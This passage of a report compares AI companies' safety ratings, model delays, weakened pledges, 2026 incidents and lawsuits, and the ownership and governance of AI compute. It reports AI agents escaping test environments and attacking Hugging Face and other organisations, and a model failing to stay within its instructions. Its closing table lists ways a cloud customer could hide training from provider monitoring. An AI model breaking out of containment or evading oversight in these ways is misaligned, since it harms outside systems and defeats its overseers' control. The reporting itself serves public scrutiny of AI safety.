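The large technology firms Google, Meta and Alibaba average 1.40 on the institute's index, slightly above the 1.21 average of the six labs, including xAI. But SpaceX had already bought xAI when the reviewers graded it. Counting xAI with the large firms reverses the order, lowering their average to 1.21 and raising the labs' average to 1.32. Both differences are much smaller than the 2.33-point gap between Anthropic and Mistral, which are both independent labs.

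SaferAI's scores are just as ambiguous. With Magic counted among the labs and G42 left out, the five labs average 20% and the six large firms 17%. But the median lab scored 16% and the median large firm 18%. Anthropic and OpenAI raise the labs' average, while the other three average less than 12%.

The difference between the average scores of startups and large firms accounts for about 1% of the variation in the institute's index and 4% in SaferAI's study, where variation is measured by squared distance from the overall average. Splitting the same companies into two groups at random would account for 12.5% and 10% on average, so these ratings provide no evidence that the distinction matters.

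The Chinese companies make the point without any statistics. Z.ai, an independent lab, scored 0.88, and Alibaba, a large technology firm, scored 0.87.

Startups and large firms seem to differ in whether they publish a safety framework. Stelling and colleagues name six organisations that promised one in connection with the Seoul summit and had not published it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and a research institute in Abu Dhabi. None is a large technology firm. A young company may struggle to spare people to write one, although Cohere and Magic managed it. Alibaba, a large firm with plenty of staff, neither promised a framework nor published one.

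### What the ratings can and cannot measure

Both samples are small, and Magic is the only early-stage company in either. The ratings therefore provide little evidence about the judgment-proof problem, which applies most clearly to companies like Magic or Thinking Machines Lab.

The grades also depend on the reviewers' judgement, because the institute let each reviewer decide how much weight to give each indicator. It keeps individual grades confidential. The institute is an advocacy body and chose the reviewers itself, including the founders of two campaign groups. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company filled in the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. A careful company that disagrees with the institute about policy would lose some credit, but two indicators cannot explain a gap as wide as the one between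 Anthropic and Mistral.

A larger problem is that the reviewers saw mostly what companies chose to publish. They could not easily tell a secretive company from a careless one, and the institute could not check companies' claims. According to its report, the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation. Companies that report to officials instead of the public may look worse than they are.

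SaferAI's scores measure what companies promise. Its researchers checked whether a framework described a process, but not whether the process was good or whether the company followed it. xAI, for example, promised to share the results of its safety tests, but released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual document reporting them. An earlier draft of xAI's framework set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits for hacking, and the final framework, published in August, left the limits out.

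SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. SaferAI scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% includes credit for commitments that Anthropic has since weakened.

Agreement between the two sets of ratings is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks. The ratings still disagree about Meta and Google. Meta scores one point higher than Google in SaferAI's study because its framework makes firmer commitments about modelling risks and monitoring released models, while Google's leaves more to the company's discretion. Google scores well above Meta on the index, which also covers research, testing and harm already done.

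When the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, it considered OpenAI the leader in risk assessment. Less than six weeks later, OpenAI's agents attacked another company during a test. A high grade for measuring what a model can do evidently did not guarantee that OpenAI could contain the model during testing. The reviewers had noticed a related weakness. OpenAI had said that outside testing of a model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

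### Holding models back

How companies act when safety costs them money is better evidence of their safety record than what they publish. Few comparable figures exist for safety spending. Anthropic once said that 6% of its computing power went to safety work, according to BusinessToday's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’*. If that share still held in the first half of 2026, safety work accounted for about $540 million of the company's $8.95 billion computing bill. Without the same figure from Google or Meta, nobody can say whether that is a lot.

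Delays in training are easier to see. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after the July attack the company paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, for two weeks. The largest run it had planned stayed on hold until 28 August. In late September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

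OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its instructions in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This decision was more expensive than a pause in training, since customers would have paid for the model. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because businesses are reluctant to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. By late October, thezvi was expecting a version 6.2, which suggests that OpenAI lost some months of sales rather than the whole product.

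Anthropic's longest delay, holding back Mythos from February to June, came before any public accident. Its later delays are harder to interpret. In its October prospectus, it disclosed a training delay meant to protect its models' weights and other intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. A thief with the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run the model without its safeguards. But the weights are also the most valuable thing Anthropic owns, so even a company indifferent to the public might have delayed training to protect them.

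Anthropic made a clearer sacrifice when it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract as a result. The institute's reviewers still criticised Anthropic's other military work, including a reported link to an air strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Asked about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system.

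Large technology firms have delayed models too. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had postponed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He cited the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, and the model was still in an evaluation period in late October, according to thezvi. Firms often limit a model's first release for other reasons, so this may not have been a safety decision.

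More of the known delays come from the two big startup labs than from large firms. These delays don't necessarily show greater caution, because OpenAI's pauses followed a serious failure of its own, and a company that had contained its agents would have had less reason to stop. Companies also choose which delays to announce and what reason to give. Safety sounds like a better reason than a shortage of chips, and outsiders usually cannot tell which is the real one.

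### Weaker promises

Two independent labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, and two large technology firms, Google DeepMind and Meta, all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if a model became too dangerous, according to the Future of Life Institute. This suggests that neither group is more committed to safety than the other.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy replaced its commitment to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. The reviewers thought that Google had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backed away from its own.

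The escape clauses seem to have more to do with competition than with shareholders. All four companies compete for the same customers, but in February Anthropic had private investors and a trust that would choose most of its directors, while Meta had public shareholders and a founder with most of the votes. Despite these differences, they have similar escape clauses.

Anthropic had also begun to soften its policy well before 2026. In September 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time its models needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards without fully keeping that promise. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that its policy did state which capabilities would trigger the fourth level.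 The original promise also covered tests for early warning signs, which the newer policy described in less detail.

The same four companies once banned military uses of their models but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also said they would support a slowdown or pause in frontier development under certain conditions. The institute notes that each wanted competitors in several countries to stop at the same time, and that none offered to go first.

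Counting broken promises is biased against companies that made promises. DeepSeek signed no commitments at Seoul and published no framework, so it had no pledge to weaken. Anthropic has the longest list of retreats partly because it made the most commitments, and it still scored higher than every other company after the February change.

### Models that entered other organisations' systems

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, was the most serious of several incidents in 2026. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI had worked out that its agents were responsible. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July,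 according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI restricted access to the model, brought in outside security experts and published their findings along with its own. It also promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated places to test them. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. That admission is more damaging than the attack itself, because it means the company had not taken a precaution its staff had identified.

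In September OpenAI also reported that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

Anthropic had similar failures. It said in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Its October prospectus described four models that had reached real computer systems during security tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. NDTV called these failures previously undisclosed, though some may have been included in the July announcement.

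Anthropic blamed an error that had left the test environment connected to the internet during tests with an outside partner. It said it had notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. It then suspended some of its security tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning.

Companies that do not depend on AI models alone for their income have also had AI systems act without permission. Meta has said that its AI systems hacked into places they should not have, KPBS reports. OpenAI's spokesman claimed that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, which would include Google. The institute's reviewers mention a case in which an Alibaba model acted without permission, and thought Alibaba had handled it properly.

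Incident counts are an unreliable way to rank companies' safety records, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't look. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months later, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI published rules for disclosing such events even when it is unsure how much they matter. If it follows them, its count will rise relative to other companies' counts.

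### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, in the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. He accuses them of breaching the state's unfair competition law by misleading the public about how safely they test their models, and of creating a public nuisance by endangering other people's systems.

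California's complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more often than it had publicly disclosed. The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted messages. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested these allegations.

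Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to test its models safely and give up profits from its risky practices. He also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, which OpenAI would take in every two minutes or so at its reported revenue of $50 billion a year. The court could count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled, but the order to change its testing would probably cost OpenAI more than the penalties.

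Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth". L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office as saying that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment. Proving this would show that OpenAI was careless, but not that independent labs in general are. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, but he has sued only OpenAI.

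OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. It is right that other companies have also had failures, but that would be a poor defence if OpenAI's were more frequent or if it had misled people about them. A fair comparison would require counting failures at Anthropic, Google and Meta by the same method.

The suit may also affect what companies disclose. The state drew partly on OpenAI's own published reports, so a competitor's lawyers might conclude that publishing less is safer. But the allegations of misleading the public and withholding information also give companies a reason to be candid. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows that attorneys general elsewhere want more disclosure too.

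### What best explains the differences?

Whether a company is a startup or a large firm explains very little of its safety rating, and companies of both kinds have delayed models, weakened pledges and lost control of agents. The capability of a company's models, the country whose rules apply to it and the people who run it explain the ratings better.

Model capability is the explanation that best fits the incidents and delayed releases. An agent has to be good at hacking before it can break into another company, and a developer can hold back a dangerous model only if it has built one. OpenAI and Anthropic may appear so often in the record of 2026 simply because their models reached this level of capability early. More capable models also draw scrutiny from governments, journalists and large customers, which gives a company reasons to publish tests and policies.

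Compute does not explain the ratings as well. xAI was among the five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025, yet it scored 0.65, below Z.ai and Alibaba, so having the resources to build frontier models evidently does not ensure that a company is careful or is rated as careful.

Nationality accounts for about half of the variation in the institute's index. The five American companies average 1.78 and the other four 0.64. American rules, such as California's statute on safety frameworks, probably don't explain the gap. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, more than two years before the statute took effect, and Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has stricter rules on AI than the United States. The European Commission was not due to gain the power to fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, two months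 after the cutoff for the reviewers' evidence, so later editions of the index will be a better test of European law.

Leadership is the best explanation for the differences among the American labs. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all began as independent labs in the same state and had enormous computing power, yet they scored 2.66, 2.28 and 0.65 respectively. Company type and national rules cannot account for a gap that wide, but the choices of founders and managers probably can. For example, Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract, and xAI deleted limits that its own model had exceeded.

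However, this explanation was reached by elimination, and other differences between the companies may account for what it attributes to leadership. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which want predictable models. It is also two years older than xAI and has had longer to hire safety researchers. Rankings also change under the same leader. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth under Zuckerberg after publishing a fuller framework, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh under Musk after failing to return the questionnaire for the first time.

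The data cannot separate the effect of capability from that of nationality, because nearly all the most capable developers are American. They also cannot separate the effect of a company's leaders from that of its culture and customers, because each company has only one set of each. Anthropic's stock market listing offers a cleaner comparison, because it changed the company's shareholders and little else. If Anthropic's grades fall in the next editions of the index while OpenAI's hold steady, that would be some evidence that the stock market affects safety. However, the comparison would involve only two companies, one of which is being sued.

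## Who owns the computing power that frontier AI needs?

Independent labs differ from large technology firms more clearly in who owns their chips than in their safety records. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, often from companies that sell competing models, so a lab whose founders are protected from shareholder pressure may still depend on a competitor for the compute to train its next model.

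### Owning, renting and using

Amazon buys a chip and installs it in Indiana, and Anthropic rents it to run Claude. Ownership figures count that chip as Amazon's, although Anthropic uses it. Epoch AI began tracking chip use separately from ownership in September, with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Chips also differ in speed, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and a chip with twice its peak speed counts as two. Epoch AI takes these speeds from manufacturers' specifications and warns that chips have different strengths. A fast chip may spend much of its time waiting for data from memory, for example, so two companies with equal totals can do different amounts of work.

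The ownership figures are estimates too. Nvidia has disclosed that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, and Epoch AI divides that half among the likely buyers using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. Another Epoch AI summary puts the five companies' share at about two-thirds rather than 71%.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, from May 2026, of what the five best-supplied developers were using at the end of 2025.

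| Developer | H100-equivalents used | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Rented |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Rented |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly its own |
| Google DeepMind | Probably just under half of Google's 4 to 5 million | Google's |
| Meta's AI lab | Probably fewer than OpenAI | Mostly Meta's |

Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then. If a chip takes three months to install, about 16 million were running, and if it takes six months, about 12 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the running total, and the labs inside Google and Meta perhaps another 15%. Together, the five therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest goes to recommending videos and advertisements or running smaller developers' models.

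The figure for OpenAI is the most reliable, because the company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI converted this into chips by assuming a mix of Nvidia models, and got a similar result from reported spending of $16 billion on cloud services. The figure for Anthropic rests partly on an internal OpenAI memo, which is a weaker source because it is a competitor's guess. Both figures leave out the chips that Microsoft, Amazon and Google use to run the labs' models for their own cloud customers, which might add a quarter.

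These estimates make Google's advantage look smaller than its ownership suggests. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of that goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with Google's search engine and advertising. Epoch AI could not tell whether DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI.

### Where Anthropic's money goes

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's investors, resellers, suppliers and rivals, so some money flows from them to Anthropic and back. In 2025, customers spent about $2.16 billion on Claude through Amazon and Google, which kept roughly 16% of it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). That year Anthropic spent more than its entire revenue on compute, much of it from Amazon and Google, which had supplied part of the money as investors.

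According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through those three companies' clouds, and its fees to them and other sales partners were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier.

Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) that at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in that period went to serving customers, and at least two-thirds went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The company runs all this work on one shared pool of chips. If a supplier cut its capacity, Anthropic would have to turn customers away or slow its research.

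The next table lists the contracts in the October prospectus, as reported by Tom's Hardware. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom's help. Nscale and Lambda are smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPUs) | About $161.2 billion in rent | Five-year leases | No, except on default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google breaches the contract |
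| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure its site in time |
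| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First chips in 2027 | Only if AMD breaches the contract |
| Google and others (more TPUs) | $125 to $150 billion, estimated | Delivered 2028 to 2031 | Not stated; payment depends on delivery |

Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that if Anthropic spends less than the $110 billion agreed in its contract with Amazon, it must pay the difference. If it needed only $80 billion of Amazon's services by 2036, it would still owe the other $30 billion.

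### Why the published totals differ

Newspaper estimates of Anthropic's commitments range from $417 billion to $807 billion. Most of the gap comes from counting different contracts at different dates.

Reuters gave the $417 billion figure for early 2026. It is close to the total for Anthropic's four largest non-cancellable contracts, with Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which came to $413.7 billion in the confidential draft prospectus. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* (2026), which summarises a *Fortune* report, dates the same sum to 31 December 2025. That is probably too early, because Anthropic signed its big expansions with Google and Amazon in April, and Reuters found only $54.6 billion of non-cancellable commitments at the end of 2025. *Fortune* reached $567 billion by adding the TPUs due between 2028 and 2031.

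CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026) gives another Reuters figure, $518 billion. This matches the sum of the four contracts plus up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX and $20 billion for AMD. The four contracts make up 80% of the total, the same share that Reuters described as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

*The Wall Street Journal* also worked from a draft. Its figure of about $450 billion, repeated in Business Standard's *Anthropic may spend $750 billion on computing costs as IPO plans advance* (2026), covers signed agreements over seven to ten years, most of which cannot be cancelled. The itemised contracts do not add up to exactly that amount. The newspaper's $750 billion figure is a forecast of possible spending. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026), it combines more than $600 billion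 already committed with up to $150 billion still under negotiation.

Anthropic left the total for its computing commitments blank in the October prospectus, so journalists added up the contracts. Tom's Hardware got $782 billion to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns that such totals mix firm obligations with spending that may never happen. The Tom's Hardware total includes $120.5 billion for the SpaceX contract, which Anthropic can leave at three months' notice.

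The company disclosed the missing figure in its amendment of 10 November, nine days before the listing. It had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). This is the best figure for the whole obligation, but it includes payments until 2045, so it is not directly comparable with the estimates for seven to ten years.

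The $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 is the more useful number for judging whether Anthropic can pay. The company's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year at that pace. If revenue stopped growing, the compute bill would consume all of it, and Anthropic would have to pay its staff from its cash. It had ample funds at the end of September, before the share sale, with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines.

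### What a supplier can do to a tenant

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its business could suffer if suppliers "curtailed, repriced, or terminated" its access to compute. A long contract protects it against some of this risk. But when demand exceeds the capacity it has reserved, it has to buy more at short notice, usually at a higher price. In the spring of 2026, the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30%.

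When chips are scarce, a cloud company also decides whom to supply first, and it may prefer its own model builders. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026) reported that Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft because those companies increasingly saw it as a competitor. Such favoritism is hard to distinguish from an ordinary shortage. Anthropic also disclosed that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the chips, had at times been unable to meet demand.

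The cloud companies can also see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms. Google, for instance, might learn what a bank pays for Claude and offer the bank Gemini for less. Anthropic mentioned the general risk in its prospectus but gave no example of a cloud company misusing such information.

Suppliers gain more influence over AI companies when they also lend them money. Broadcom may lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to help pay its rent, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026). The interest rate is normally 9%, but if Anthropic misses revenue targets, it rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the debt into shares at 15% below the market price. Amazon will provide its promised $15 billion of financing in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic brings computing capacity into use.

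These contracts matter more than the suppliers' shareholdings. Amazon holds non-voting shares in Anthropic and has neither a director nor an observer on its board. Amazon's agreement caps its stake at 12% and Google's caps its stake at 14.99%, although each supplier can waive its own limit.

Engineering can tie a lab to a supplier even without an exclusive contract. In Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), Richard Werner, a partner at the law firm, explains that developers tune a model and its training software to a particular kind of chip. Moving the work to another kind takes a lot of engineering and may make the model slower. Replacing years of software also takes longer than renegotiating a contract, which two companies can do in a few weeks.

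### How OpenAI loosened Microsoft's hold

OpenAI began with a much more restrictive arrangement. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. By early 2025, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology firms, Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue and could block OpenAI's conversion into an ordinary business.

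Microsoft and OpenAI settled the matter in OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025. Microsoft received about 27% of the new company, a stake worth around $135 billion according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*. It also kept a share of OpenAI's revenue and access to its technology until 2032. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts.

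OpenAI had already signed up Oracle, CoreWeave and Google as additional suppliers of computing power by the end of 2025, and it expanded its deal with Amazon in February 2026. By May, Amazon was also selling OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers, which Microsoft's exclusive rights had previously prevented.

By contrast, Werner says that Amazon has no comparable rights to Anthropic's technology and that he knew of no widely reported revenue share. But Anthropic does pay cloud providers a share of the sales they handle. In 2025 these payments came to about $351 million, just under 8% of its revenue, compared with the 20% that OpenAI owed Microsoft.

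### Renting from Elon Musk

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing power from SpaceX. The deal covered all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Musk built to train xAI's models, and part of its successor. Colossus 1 held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of the computing power xAI was using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes xAI before its merger with SpaceX as the only major developer of its kind that owned most of its compute. Musk began renting out some of this compute while expanding the second site for xAI.

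Anthropic originally agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which cites SpaceX's prospectus. By October Anthropic had enlarged the deal and expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered the full capacity in December.

Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027. Anthropic would then be committed to only about $9 billion at any time, but Musk, who owns a competing lab, could also take the chips back within three months. Under the Google and Amazon contracts, by contrast, Anthropic can rely on having the capacity but must pay for it even if it doesn't need it.

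### What a large tenant can do in return

Anthropic protects itself mainly by spreading work across several suppliers. It has written software that distributes tasks among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can use whatever is available and no single supplier can stop it completely. It is also developing Anthropic Direct, under which it leases its own capacity while other companies provide the land, electricity and data-centre operations. This would reduce its dependence on rivals, but it would still need other companies' chips.

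AI startups have bargaining power because suppliers want their business badly enough to make concessions. In November 2025 Microsoft, despite its large stake in OpenAI, promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Commits $30 Billion To Expand Azure Capacity* reported that Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI got even better terms from AMD in October 2025. In exchange for promising to buy AMD's chips in bulk, it received the right to acquire up to about 10% of AMD for a cent a share if it met certain milestones.

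A supplier can also become dependent on its customer. In October 2026 several banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover the shortfall if the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion. Its maximum exposure is about $43 billion, so it has a strong interest in Anthropic's survival.

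Customers also want the labs' models. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together receive 86% of what American businesses spend on language model APIs, Observer reported. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and based its estimates partly on a survey, so the exact figure may be inaccurate. Still, a cloud company that refused to offer Claude or GPT would give its customers a good reason to use another cloud.

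### What the competition authorities found

The US Federal Trade Commission examined these partnerships before most of the large contracts existed. It ordered the companies to hand over documents, and in January 2025 its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a report on Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares or revenue rights, and in some cases the right to be consulted or to exclude other suppliers. The labs had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services.

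The Commission's staff thought these terms might make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers and for the labs to change suppliers. They also worried that cloud companies had access to sensitive technical and business information that others did not. Their study did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. According to Anthropic's later prospectus, the circular spending and the access to information continued on a much larger scale.

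Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether the deals were really mergers, and mostly decided that they were not:

| Deal | CMA's decision |
|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral (May 2024) | Microsoft's small investment gave it no material influence |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI (September 2024) | Hiring most of Inflection's staff counted as a merger, but did not threaten competition enough for a full investigation |
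| Amazon and Anthropic (September 2024) | Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic (November 2024) | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI (March 2025) | Microsoft had had material influence since 2019, but had not gained control |

These decisions provide limited reassurance. British merger law applies when one company has gained influence or control over another, and a lab can depend heavily on a supplier that has neither. In the OpenAI case, the CMA took account of OpenAI's falling reliance on Microsoft for compute, and said its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. The Amazon decision depended partly on Anthropic's British sales being below £70 million. At Anthropic's 2026 revenue, a new deal would be unlikely to escape review on that ground.

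The CMA also studied the cloud market as a whole and concluded in July 2025 that competition was not working well, because Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending and customers found it hard to switch. The study was about ordinary business customers, few of whom have OpenAI's bargaining power.

### Do the owners of compute win either way?

The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that large cloud companies profit from scarce compute because they control the supply, and from cheap compute because they can deliver their own products for less. They also own the software and marketplaces through which most businesses would buy AI. On this view, every dollar a lab raises strengthens the large firms it hopes to challenge, and even smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave depend on those firms for customers.

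The money has largely gone where AI Now expected. The five hyperscalers' share of compute and the share of Anthropic's revenue that came through cloud providers both rose during 2024 and 2025. In Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), a venture investor at ADP said that infrastructure companies would capture "the most certain returns". But these companies have to build the data centres first, and they could be left with idle ones if their tenants failed.

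Compute suppliers have lost power over the labs' decisions since AI Now wrote. Microsoft used its position to get good terms from OpenAI, but it did not stop the restructuring and it lost its exclusivity. Anthropic has several suppliers that would each like more of its business. Both labs have been increasing their compute faster than the hyperscalers as a group. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's total tripled.

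The labs' new leverage comes from their size, so it does little for an early-stage startup. A company with $2 billion cannot offer Amazon a ten-year contract or ask AMD for shares. It has to pay the market price for whatever computing power the largest buyers leave, and there may soon be less of it. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their use each year while the total triples. Within five years, they would be using about 80% of the total.

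## Should cloud providers police the developers who rent from them?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so their cloud providers could monitor how they use it. Some researchers want governments to require cloud providers to verify their largest customers' identities, keep records of what those customers rent, report very large training runs, and cut off developers that break safety rules. Banks already do similar work for governments by checking customers' identities and reporting suspicious payments.

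The idea owes much to two papers from early 2024. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argued that chips are easier to regulate than the other things AI needs. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but a data centre with thousands of chips is hard to hide, its capacity is easy to measure, and its owner can lock people out. Several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, a large cloud customer, and the coauthors did not all agree on which policies were desirable.

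*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how cloud companies could protect models from theft, keep records, verify customers' claims and enforce the rules. For example, a provider could refuse to supply the chips for a very large training run until the developer proved it had notified the government. A regulator could then oversee many developers through a few cloud companies.

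These checks would apply only to customers renting enough chips for a frontier model, so they would barely affect most early-stage startups. Small cloud companies might suffer more, because they have less revenue than Amazon or Google to pay for monitoring systems. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this could strengthen the largest cloud providers.

### What a provider can see

Cloud companies know a lot about how much computing a customer does and little about what it is for. The table summarises Heim and colleagues' findings, which draw partly on interviews with providers.

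| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it reveals | How a customer could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses and payment details | Yes | Who is renting | False documents |
| Number of chips and hours rented | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have done | By splitting the work among providers |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Whether the work looks like training | By changing the work, which makes it slower |
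| How busy each chip is | Some providers do | How much computing the customer did | By changing the work, which makes it slower |
| Code, training data and test results | No | What the model is and how the developer tested it | No need to |

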